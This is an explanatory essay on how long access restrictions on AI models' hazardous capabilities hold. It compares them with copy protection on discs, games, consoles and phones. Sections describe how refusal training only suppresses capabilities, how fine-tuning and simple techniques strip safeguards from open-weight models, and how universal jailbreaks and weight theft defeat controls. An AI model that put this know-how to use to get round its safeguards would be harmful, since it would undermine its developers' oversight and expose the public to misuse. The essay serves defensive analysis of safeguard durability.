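# How long restrictions on an AI model's hazardous capabilities last

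## What it means to restrict something a model can already do

Some AI models can help a person break into a computer network or work with a dangerous virus. The companies that build these models usually want to keep that help from most users while selling everything else the model can do. They usually do this with access restrictions, which leave the ability in the model but try to keep some people from using it. A company may train the model to decline certain questions, use a smaller AI system to block some requests before they reach the model, or check who a customer is before giving them access to the full product. Film studios and console makers have had a similar problem for decades, since a disc has to contain the film that its copy protection guards.

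How long a restriction lasts depends a good deal on the capability it restricts. A capability is something a model can do when a person draws it out fully, whether or not ordinary users see it. For example, a model that declines to discuss a subject may still be able to give detailed information about it.

### How a capability gets into the weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly its many small processing units act on one another. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, the developer feeds it a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts the text badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes pre-training runs that use billions or trillions of examples and take weeks or months on tens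 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers don't choose each fact a model learns. If the training text includes virology papers, knowing some virology helps the model predict them, so training pushes it to learn some. That knowledge is stored as small adjustments to weights that the model also uses for other subjects, so the developer has no separate virology file to delete.

A shorter stage, post-training, then turns this raw model into a product. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. What does that do to the knowledge the model already has? Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, considered three possibilities. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) might delete the old capability, strengthen another capability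 that the model then uses instead, or add a thin layer that changes the output while the old capability keeps working.

To find out, Jain and colleagues worked with models small enough to examine part by part. In one task, they took a model that could already count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the new examples, the second letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the first, so the model could get those examples right by counting the first letter and adding that number, without learning to count the second. They call this kind of add-on a "wrapper", and they typically found that fine-tuning had produced one. Often the wrapper sat in so few weights that removing them brought the old skill back. A simple readout from inside the model could still recover the old answers, and retraining on the original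 kind of data restored the skill within a few steps.

Letter-counting is very different from virology, and the most realistic test in that work used a small model trained on simple children's stories, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still describe safety fine-tuning as often suppressing existing capabilities without removing them. Even methods designed to erase capabilities can fall short. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tested a technique meant to make a model lose everything outside one chosen field. Harmful behaviour returned after a small amount of further training, which suggested that the technique had suppressed the capabilities rather than fully erased them.

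Refusal training can leave a model's knowledge intact because it rewards the model only for giving a different answer. A small change near the output is usually the easiest way to earn that reward.

### Available, restricted, removed

A capability is available when any user can get it by asking. It is restricted when the model has it but an access restriction keeps some users from using it. It is removed when the model lacks it, either because the developer changed the trained model or because the developer never taught it the capability. A developer can offer the same weights to two sets of customers with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

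Restricting a capability and removing it can look identical to a user, who gets nothing useful in either case. Trying to restore the capability is a practical way to tell them apart. It was only restricted if training on a few hundred examples brings it back, and it was effectively removed if restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. Many real cases will fall somewhere between.

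Removing a capability doesn't guarantee that it stays gone either, because anyone who can train the model can in principle teach it the capability again. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues add that a model that never learned something may still get it from an outside tool such as online search.

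### What an attacker can touch

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and people use it over the internet. An ordinary user can only send text and receive text, so an attacker with that access has to work through the conversation. The company keeps control of the weights, the classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers), the usage logs and the power to close accounts. If a safeguard fails, the company can change it for all users at once.

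Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains a version of the model on them and hosts the result. The company keeps the weights, but the customer influences how they change. Given the wrapper result, Jain and colleagues warn that a customer could accidentally remove a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for an apparently unrelated task. The company can still inspect the examples and screen the finished model's answers, which it can't do once others have the weights.

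An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Anyone who downloads it can choose not to run a classifier alongside it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, adds that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal behaviour from such models, and that developers cannot patch weaknesses in copies they no longer host. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

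Developers have good reasons to release weights anyway. Researchers can study the model, small organisations can adapt it to a neglected language, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. But any restriction then has to keep working when the people it is meant to restrict have their own copy of the model and can modify it.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. As a precaution, developers often block some requests that are probably harmless, and what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak works only on those. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific harmful thing that the safeguards were meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

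Narrow jailbreaks are nearly unavoidable. Anthropic considers every safeguard in the industry vulnerable to them and thinks people will probably eventually find universal jailbreaks too. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The distinction matters because causing serious harm often takes a long time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about AISI's testing, Davies described universal jailbreaks as those that let a user carry out harmful processes needing many exchanges with the model. This is different from getting a model to make a single toxic remark. Somebody attempting a dangerous laboratory project would have new questions as the work went on and attempts failed, including some they could not have foreseen.

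Suppose such a project needs forty answers, and each narrow jailbreak takes five hours to find and yields only one. The attacker would need 200 hours, plus any time spent on questions where no jailbreak turns up. A universal jailbreak that takes sixty hours to find would yield all forty answers, as well as answers to any questions the attacker thinks of later. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, saying that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

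A jailbreak's breadth is a good guide to its danger when the harm takes many steps, but less so for cyberattacks, where a single output can be enough. One previously unknown flaw in widely used software may be more useful to a criminal than many answers on other subjects, and Anthropic's scale allows a higher rating for a narrow jailbreak that reveals such a flaw.

### Four measures of durability

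The simplest measure is the calendar time from release to first break. It is easy to understand, but people can disagree about what counts as a break. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was no real jailbreak. Depending on whose definition is used, the safeguard either failed almost immediately or had not yet failed. Calendar time also depends on how many people try to break the safeguard.

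The expert hours needed to break a safeguard, or the money that buys them, come closer to measuring the strength of the safeguard itself. When AISI compared two systems released six months apart, its experts took ten minutes to break the older one's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the newer one's. Those figures come from red-teaming, in which people are authorised to try to break a safeguard so that the developer can improve it. Davies calls time spent a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on the subject as much as on the model. One system's safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics.

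The third measure is the share of attempts that succeed, and here the number of attempts matters a lot. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around half when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and a half chance over ten attempts would mean a *p* of about 6.7%. So a safeguard that blocks 93% of attempts could still fail half the time against an attacker who gets ten. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, and a figure for a single attempt will tend to make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

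The last period runs from when a protection is broken to when it is repaired. Its length depends on renewability, the ability to replace a broken protection in products already in use. The developer of a hosted model can do this, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

These measures can disagree badly. Take two invented safeguards, each on a hosted model.

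| Measure | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time to first break | 9 months | 2 days |
| Expert work behind that break | 5 hours | 60 hours |
| Share of known attacks that succeed in testing | 0.1% | 1% |
| Time from break to repair | 6 weeks | 1 day |

Restriction A protects a little-known model, and nobody skilled tries to break it until the ninth month. Its low attack success rate was measured against a fixed list of old attacks. The first expert to try uses a new attack and breaks the restriction in an afternoon. At launch, restriction B's developer offers a cash prize for breaking it, and a dozen experts start work the same morning.

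A is the easier target for a project that needs weeks of steady help, even though it looks far better than B on calendar time and on the test of known attacks. A's first break took a twelfth as much work as B's, and the hole then stayed open for 42 days. Even if somebody broke B once a month for a year, it would be open for only about 12 days in all, and never for two days in a row. An attacker who needs just one answer in one afternoon might prefer B, because it would give them twelve chances instead of one.

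### Who is trying to get in

The curious user spends an evening trying jailbreaks that are circulating online. Almost any restriction stops this person unless a working jailbreak is already public, so Anthropic rates a jailbreak partly on how easily someone could obtain it.

A skilled hobbyist may spend weeks getting past a restriction for fun, then publish the method for everyone else to use. However, skill at prompting is separate from skill at causing harm, and someone who is very good at getting past a classifier may have no idea whether the biology in the model's answer is correct. AISI cautions that its break times do not measure whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. It also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack.

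Criminal groups have money and a reason to keep trying. They can hire people with the skills they lack and open new accounts when a company closes the old ones. They want a method that works repeatedly, which again favours broad jailbreaks. A restriction works against them if breaking it costs more than the crime would earn, even if an expert could break it.

A state can do all of this, and it may not need to use the developer's service if it can steal the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. A successful attacker would effectively have a private open-weight model, without the developer's classifiers, account checks or repair team to restrict its use.

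## How long copy protection on discs, television and games held

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what a buyer can do with a copy of a film, song, book or game. Its basic weakness is that the seller has to give the buyer the key along with the locked copy. A scrambled film on a disc, for example, can be watched only if the player contains the key that unscrambles it. Ordinary encryption protects a message from strangers who intercept it, whereas DRM has to restrict the intended recipient. The seller can only hide the key, in a chip or in deliberately tangled code, and hope that it takes a long time to find.

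Open-weight models are the closest parallel in AI, because users have their own copy of the model. Customers of a hosted model can use it without receiving a copy.

### One break supplies everyone

In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft made the best-known argument that DRM cannot work for long, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" to mean any network through which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to friends swapping discs. They assumed that some users will always get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, because experts break the lock or the work leaks before it is locked. They also assumed that people will copy what they find interesting and that fast connections link them.

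If that is right, the lock's difficulty for a typical customer hardly matters. If a million people buy a game and one buyer in 100,000 can break its protection, then on average ten of them can break it, and the chance that none can is about 0.005%. Even if the lock were so much harder that only one buyer in a million could break it, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of them could. That person posts an unlocked copy, which the others can download without any skill.

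Both unlocked films and the tools for unlocking them can spread this way. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by breaking one player also unlocks everyone else's. Giving each player its own secrets helps because a tool built around one player's secrets may not work on another, but it doesn't stop people from sharing a film that someone has already copied.

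The argument depends on how well the darknet works. When people passed floppy disks and tapes by hand, a copy could take days or weeks to arrive. Biddle and colleagues accept that even weak copy protection is highly effective if people share only in small, isolated groups, and that even sophisticated protection is useless if copies reach everyone instantly. They thought legal action was the most powerful tool against sharing. It had already closed the big central music servers and effectively shut Napster, a file-sharing service that depended on a central index. They limited their claim to mass-market goods sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous people, which excludes military and industrial secrets.

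None of this shows how long the first break will take. Some locked consoles and phones went years without being broken, and the times for films, television and games vary widely.

### Discs, cables and satellite cards

| System | What it protected | Launch | First public break | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | DVD films | November 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years |
| AACS | HD DVD and Blu-ray films | Spring 2006 | December 2006 | About 9 months |
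| HDCP | Video passing from a player to a screen | 2000 | September 2010, after researchers described the weakness in 2001 | About 10 years |
| DirecTV's first smart cards | US satellite channels | 1994 | Mid-1990s | Roughly 2 years |
| SDMI watermarks | Music | Never launched | Autumn 2000 | About 3 weeks of public testing |
| Denuvo | PC games | September 2014 | December 2014 | About 10 weeks |

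The DVD scrambling system, CSS, failed when a Norwegian teenager and two anonymous collaborators released a program called DeCSS. Film studios sued people who posted it and won in the US courts, while a Norwegian court acquitted the teenager. By then the code was on websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. The studios had no good technical fix, because CSS used short keys and had no working way to block a compromised player. A new scrambling system would have left millions of existing players unable to play new discs.

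Three years may also overstate how strong CSS was. Biddle and colleagues point out that the break came very soon after better compression, bigger disks and faster connections made it practical to share video. Before that, there was less reason to break it. They also describe DVDs as a runaway commercial success, so permanently broken copy protection evidently didn't ruin the business.

The companies behind the next generation of discs designed AACS with that failure in mind, so that its protection could be renewed by revoking leaked keys. Each player holds a set of secret device keys, and each disc carries a block of data from which any approved player can calculate the key to the film. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body changes the block on future discs so that those keys no longer yield the film's key, while other players still work. Because the keys are arranged in a branching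 tree, excluding a player adds only about two entries to the block, however many players exist.

In December 2006, a programmer using the name muslix64 released a tool for copying protected HD DVDs, and one for Blu-ray discs followed in January. Users had to find the keys themselves, but in February somebody found one that worked on all the discs then on sale. The licensing body sent legal letters to websites that published the key, and the publicity spread it much further. The licensing body also revoked the compromised software players' keys, and discs with a replacement key reached shops on 22 May 2007. About a week earlier, people had reported extracting that key from a preview disc.

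So the repair worked as designed but did not extend the protection at all on that occasion. Revocation also doesn't affect discs that have already been pressed. A disc from 2006 keeps its old block permanently, so the old key will always open it. Honest customers also had to update their player software to play new films.

HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a player and a television, nominally lasted the longest of these systems. Its master key didn't appear online until September 2010, but cryptographers had shown in 2001 that anyone who collected the secret keys of about forty devices could calculate it. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that the leaked key was genuine. HDCP could revoke individual devices, but anyone with the master key could create as many new, valid-looking devices as they liked. Intel warned that it would take legal action against anyone who used the key in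 products. A later version of HDCP used different cryptography, but old televisions couldn't switch to it. The key probably took so long to appear partly because pirates had easier ways to get films.

Satellite television companies had an advantage over the makers of discs and televisions because they could replace the part that held the secrets. A subscriber's receiver took a removable smart card, so when pirates learned to alter the cards, the company could mail out new ones. DirecTV, a large US operator, replaced its first generation of cards in the late 1990s, but pirates then broke the next generation as well.

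DirecTV could also send instructions to cards already in use, because its receivers continuously picked up its signal. Over several weeks it transmitted small pieces of code that seemed to do nothing. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it sent the last piece, which permanently disabled a large share of the pirated cards that evening. DirecTV introduced another generation of cards from 2002 and withdrew the older ones over the next two years. The new cards resisted piracy much better. A break in satellite television's protection could therefore be temporary, though replacing the cards meant paying for millions of new ones.

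It helped that DirecTV sold new programmes every day, because a pirate whose card stopped working missed later broadcasts, while a pirate who had copied a film could keep watching it. Biddle and colleagues noted a remaining weakness: satellite companies changed the channel keys every few seconds, but millions of homes had to receive the same key at the same moment. A subscriber with a valid card could pass those keys on over a fast enough network. They estimated that a broadcaster's exposure was proportional to the number of customers sharing a key, which made cable companies safer because they could more cheaply send different signals to smaller groups.

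The copy protection planned by the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) never launched. SDMI, a consortium of record labels and electronics companies, planned to hide inaudible watermarks in music so that approved players would refuse unauthorised copies. In September 2000 it gave the public about three weeks to try to remove them. A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, led by the computer scientist Edward Felten, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. The consortium disputed some of this, and the music industry warned the team against publishing. The team withdrew one conference talk, went to court, and presented the work in August 2001, after SDMI had suspended its activities.

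If Biddle and colleagues were right, testing before launch spared SDMI a worse failure. They expected watermark-detecting hardware to become ineffective within days of going on sale, though customers would expect to keep it for years. They also doubted that people would want to buy it, because a player that won't play some music is less useful than one that plays everything.

### Denuvo

Denuvo, an Austrian product now owned by the security company Irdeto, protects PC games from tampering. It is built into each game's code, so crackers usually have to start again with every title. Each game is therefore a separate test of the same basic design, and for twelve years the advantage has shifted back and forth between Denuvo and the crackers.

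A Chinese group, 3DM, announced the first cracks of Denuvo in December 2014. One of the cracked games was only two weeks old, but the work behind the cracks took about a month, which was unusually long at the time. By January 2016, 3DM was close to giving up on one Denuvo game and predicted that there would soon be no free games left to play. By October 2017, crackers were breaking Denuvo within hours of a game's release. *Assassin's Creed Origins*, which combined Denuvo with two other protections, held for about three months that winter. In 2018, two games lost their protection several days before their official release dates. In 2019, the publisher of *Rage 2* undermined its own protection by selling a version without Denuvo through its own store, a kind of leak the darknet argument allows for.

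Denuvo then recovered, and before 2026 people considered it difficult or nearly impossible to crack, according to Tom's Hardware. A new kind of bypass changed this. It leaves Denuvo in the game but tricks it, and it works across many games instead of one. TechSpot reported that major releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem* were bypassed within hours. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games* reported the crackers' claim that they had bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets. Irdeto said it was preparing stronger versions for the affected games.

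These bypasses require users to switch off some of Windows's security features, so many players still prefer a conventional crack, which disables Denuvo's checks in the game itself. How long a lock appears to last depends heavily on which method is counted. For Capcom's *Pragmata*, Outlook Respawn reported a bypass two days before the official release, while InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) put the conventional crack at about a month. A cracker known as voices38 broke the protection on *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its launch day in May 2026 but took almost a year to crack *Mafia: The Old Country*. In September, voices38 and one other cracker cracked six games within a day, including one from 2023.

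So a new Denuvo game in 2026 may have no protection on release day against a determined player, and perhaps a month or more of protection against one who wants a convenient crack. The reporting gives no good reason yet to think that AI has made cracking faster. InternetUA attributes the recent pace to voices38's improved tools and the return of a second skilled cracker. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* also describes the acceleration without mentioning AI. However, crackers don't publish accounts of how they work, so they could be using AI without anyone having reported it.

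Denuvo has also used the law against crackers, suing voices38 in a US federal court in September 2026 over 26 games, without knowing who voices38 is. Van der Sar notes that the list was out of date by the time the company filed it, because more cracks had appeared. A judgment could still make it easier to take down accounts and download links. Later that month DenuvOwO, a group responsible for many of the bypasses, announced that it was stopping (Sobiraj 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*), but cracks continued (Tagliaferri 2026, *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*). The lawsuit seems to have removed one supplier, which is roughly what the Microsoft engineers would have expected the law to achieve.

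### Why a short delay can pay

Denuvo's makers have conceded that crackers eventually break every game it protects. Publishers still buy it because a game earns most of its money early. If each week's sales are 80% of the previous week's, the share of lifetime sales made in the first *n* weeks is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 59% after four weeks and 93% after twelve.

Suppose that after a game is cracked, the publisher loses a fifth of the sales it would otherwise have made. For a game that would sell a million copies uncracked, the timing of the crack makes a large difference.

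| Crack arrives | Share of sales already made | Copies lost to piracy |
|---|---|---|
| On release day | 0% | 200,000 |
| After 1 week | 20% | 160,000 |
| After 4 weeks | 59% | About 82,000 |
| After 12 weeks | 93% | About 14,000 |
| After 26 weeks | 99.7% | About 600 |

Nearly all the benefit comes in the first three months. Keeping a game uncracked from week 12 to week 26 saves sales of only about 13,000 more copies, while the publisher keeps paying for Denuvo and annoying the customers who dislike it.

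The loss of a fifth is close to what William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated from real games. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main PC games store, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated changes in revenue from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing.

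Simply comparing cracked and uncracked games could mislead if crackers targeted the most popular games first. Volckmann found no such pattern. TechSpot reports that among the games cracking groups were interested in, popularity, price, genre and gameplay did not predict a quick crack. The timing of a crack was therefore close to random, and Volckmann used that randomness to estimate the crack's effect.

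The estimated loss was about 20% of total revenue for a game cracked in its first week and close to zero for one cracked after week 12. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann sees little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months. heise online's *Games* gives the average shortfall over the first twelve weeks as 15%, with a median of 20%. Denuvo usually lasted those twelve weeks in this sample.

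These figures are good evidence that the timing of a crack matters, but weaker evidence that buying Denuvo is worthwhile. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can't show what the same games would have earned without it from customers who avoid DRM or object to the slower performance some tests have found. Reviews are also an indirect measure of sales. The data end in 2022, well before the release-day bypasses. If most ordinary players are unwilling to use those bypasses, the early weeks may still be fairly safe for publishers, but there is no comparable estimate for 2026.

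By the same arithmetic, a short lock prevents a much smaller share of the harm if the danger doesn't fade. Suppose a model could help with a certain kind of attack, and the expected harm from unrestricted access would be the same every week for five years. A four-week lock would prevent 1.5% of that harm and a twelve-week lock 4.6%. Preventing 93% would take a lock that held for more than four and a half years. A delay does more good than this if defenders use it, for example to fix the software flaws that the model could find, because the danger then shrinks while the lock holds.

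Games publishers also benefit from honest customers. Volckmann estimates that a publisher keeps about four-fifths of its revenue even after an early crack, because most customers keep paying when a free copy is available. A developer restricting a dangerous capability does not benefit in the same way, because the restriction is aimed at people who would misuse it.

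## Why some locked consoles and phones held for years

Denuvo usually protects a game for weeks or months. The lock on Microsoft's Xbox One, a games console released in 2013, went about twelve years before anyone publicly broke its deepest layer, while the lock on Apple's first iPhone lasted eleven days. Both companies wanted their devices to run only software they had approved, and had to enforce this on machines that customers owned and could take apart.

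As with DRM, the most likely attacker of a console is the customer who bought it. Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report by the security company 3mdeb on a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen.

### How a locked device works

Locked devices rely on digital signatures. The maker signs each program it approves with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce signatures. If somebody changes even one character of the program, the signature no longer matches and the device won't run it. So a console, unlike a DVD player, doesn't need to contain the maker's secret.

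The software that does the checking also needs protection, or an attacker could replace it. So the maker puts a very small first program in the boot ROM, a part of the chip whose contents nobody can change after manufacture. When the device starts, this program checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which in turn checks each game or app. Engineers call this a chain of trust. The maker can fix flaws in most of the chain with a software update, but it can fix a flaw in the boot ROM only by making new chips.

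An owner might try to reinstall an old version of the software to exploit a known flaw. To prevent this, some updates on the Xbox 360, the original Xbox's successor, permanently burn a fuse inside the processor, and the console then refuses older versions. Consoles also hold some secrets, such as the keys that decrypt games. Fail Overflow's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), a talk by a team that hacked several consoles, notes that the original Xbox had no keys unique to each machine, but its successors did. Unique keys help for the same reason they do in disc players.

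### How long the locks lasted

| Device | Launch | Time to first public break | What the break gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | 2001 | About 4 months | Linux, hobbyist software and copied games |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | About 12 months | Linux and hobbyist software (an attack on the disc drive allowed copied games separately) |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | About 4 years | Copied games and hobbyist software |
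| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Unapproved apps and use on other phone networks |
| Xbox One | 2013 | About 12 years for the boot ROM | Full control of the original model |

The figures for the first four devices come from *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010). In an earlier version of the table, Michael Steil, a programmer who had worked on running Linux on the Xbox, listed the iPhone's break time as a month. Like the break times for games, these figures depend on what counts as a break.

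Microsoft built the original Xbox in a hurry from ordinary PC parts. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, explains that Microsoft therefore couldn't build secret start-up code into the processor and put it in a neighbouring chip instead. The code had to travel between the two chips over a connection that Microsoft's developers thought was too fast for anyone to read. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, read it and recovered the secret key. Others then found that one of the checks in the chain did nothing, because Microsoft had used an unsuitable encryption method. Companies soon sold add-on chips that defeated the lock. The early ones needed 31 soldered wires, and later ones needed nine.

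Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted much longer before it failed badly. In August 2010 a company announced a USB device that let the console run copied games, and Sony soon countered it with an update, as GamesIndustry.biz reported. In December the Fail Overflow team revealed a more serious problem. Sony had made a mistake in producing its signatures that let outsiders calculate its private key, as a commenter on Slashdot (2010) explained. The key was never in the console, but anyone who had it could sign software that existing PS3s would accept. A team member told the BBC that "there is no recovery from this" except in future hardware, according to GameSpot's *PS3 hackers make breakthroughs*.

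For the Xbox One, Microsoft assumed that an attacker could tamper with everything outside the main processor, including the memory and the disc drive. 3mdeb reports that the company wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Microsoft also changed the keys between software versions, so breaking one version gave no access to the next. The boot ROM was the only critical code that it couldn't renew this way, according to *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's summary of a conference talk by the researcher Markus Gaasedelen.

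In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said nobody had cracked the Xbox One for piracy or cheating in almost six years. Chen said the same of the PlayStation 4, but that is doubtful because people were already running copied games on PS4s with older software. In 2024, researchers released an exploit for the part of the Xbox One that runs apps, but it did not reach the underlying layer that protects games.

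Gaasedelen finally broke the Xbox One's boot ROM in 2026. TechSpot describes the result as full control of the console that no update can remove. The attack required custom equipment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about one in 10,000 per try, after millions of restarts to find the right conditions. The attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. Microsoft had already replaced the Xbox One in 2020, so the lock had protected game sales for as long as the company needed it to.

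### The iPhone and the price of a flaw

People called breaking an iPhone's lock "jailbreaking" long before anyone used the word for AI models. Apple usually responded to a jailbreak with an update. In May 2020, for example, a public tool unlocked iPhones running the newest software, and Apple fixed the flaw about nine days later.

In September 2019, a researcher using the name axi0mX disclosed a boot ROM flaw that Apple couldn't patch. It affected hundreds of millions of devices, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019). The same disclosure ended the records of the iPhone 4S, which was almost eight years old, and the iPhone X, which was not quite two.

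The flaw was less useful than its reach suggests. An attacker needed the phone in hand and had to repeat the attack after every restart, according to Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*. SlashGear's *iOS checkm8 Exploit Promises Unpatchable Jailbreaks With Some Caveats* reports that newer iPhones without the flaw were already on sale. Apple therefore renewed the protection, but only for people who bought a newer phone.

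Prices for undisclosed iPhone flaws give a rough idea of how much harder the phones became to break into. Brokers buy these flaws from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2015 one broker, Zerodium, announced a $1 million payment for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. Its top offer rose to $2 million by January 2019, and in 2024 another broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million. Inflation explains little of this increase, since US consumer prices rose by only about a third between 2015 and 2024.

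The fivefold rise probably means that attacking the phones became harder, but these are advertised prices, and they reflect demand as well as difficulty. Governments might pay more because they want to spy on more phones. The prices are also for attacks on somebody else's phone from a distance, which are harder than unlocking one's own. Nor was the rise steady. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying some kinds of iPhone flaw for a few months because researchers were offering too many.

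### When skilled people have no reason to try

Steil also attributes the PS3's four years to Linux. Sony let owners install it from the start, so the hobbyists who had broken other consoles to run their own software had little reason to break this one. Sony launched a slimmer model without Linux in September 2009 and removed the option from older consoles the following April. If we count from when Sony first withdrew Linux, the PS3 lasted about 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360, which had a similar security system.

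Members of the Fail Overflow team agreed, and one wrote on Slashdot that nobody who knew what they were doing had cared about the PS3 while it ran Linux. Nintendo's GameCube also provides some support. Its security was rather weak, but it went unhacked for 12 months, which Steil attributes to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox.

Commenters on Steil's article disputed much of this. Several said that most console hackers had always wanted free games and talked about Linux to look respectable. The USB device of August 2010 could load copied games, and one commenter doubted that anyone could have developed it in the few months since Sony removed Linux from older consoles. Another pointed out that George Hotz had used the Linux option to find a way in for his partial break of January 2010. Linux may have reduced the number of attackers while making the work easier for those who remained.

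Steil acknowledges that correlation is not causation, and there are too few consoles to settle the matter. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Steil argues that hobbyists usually do the difficult early work, which pirates then use. If so, satisfying hobbyists can delay piracy even when most people who use the finished break are pirates.

Microsoft seems to have deliberately separated hobbyists from pirates. Since 2016, the owner of an ordinary Xbox One has been able to switch it into a developer mode and run homemade software. Retail games don't work in that mode, as Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains, so it is of no use to pirates. A commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer saying the mode was meant to separate the two groups, though that is weak evidence of Microsoft's motives. The Xbox One was also much better built than its predecessors,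 so its history doesn't show how much the developer mode contributed to the twelve years it held.

This kind of protection depends on skilled attackers being rare, and AI may change that. Hawking writes in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (2026) that a small number of experts used to spend months finding each new flaw. But around the end of September 2026, a PlayStation 5 exploit appeared that worked on software released only that July. Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants played a part but has no confirmation.

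AI's role is clearer for Nintendo's Switch 2. Harper (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*, reported that in October 2026 a hacker published the first break that needed no added chip, made with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The console was about 16 months old. Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, wrote that the work took about two weeks of substantial effort. Nintendo had apparently closed the flaw by 10 November, according to Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*.

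Microsoft is again trying to work with the hobbyists. Its new Xbox Labs division is embracing AI-assisted changes to games, according to *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026).

### Four conditions for a lasting lock

One thing the locks that lasted had in common was that attackers couldn't get the important secret. Huang, by contrast, could read the original Xbox's key because it passed between chips on a circuit board that he owned. Sony kept its private key to itself, which would have worked if its signatures hadn't revealed the key.

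It also helps if the maker can renew the protection, though an update may not reach every machine. For example, Fail Overflow estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million of its roughly 73 million Wiis before it fixed a flaw in their early start-up code. Those machines kept the flaw through nine updates, eight of them mainly to close security holes.

Another condition is that one person's break is hard for others to repeat. Sony's private key was a short piece of data that anyone could download and use. Gaasedelen's attack needs special equipment connected to each console, although somebody might turn it into a cheap add-on chip, as happened with the original Xbox.

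Finally, lawful users should have little reason to break the lock, because there are many of them, some are very skilled, and they may publish what they find. Apple removed one common reason for breaking the iPhone's lock when it opened the App Store in 2008, though many owners still wanted things that Apple didn't allow.

Hosted and open-weight models differ on all four.

| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
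|---|---|---|
| The secret stays out of the attacker's hands | Yes, unless somebody steals the weights | No, because every user has the weights |
| The developer can renew the protection | Yes, for all users at once | Only in new releases, since old copies keep working |
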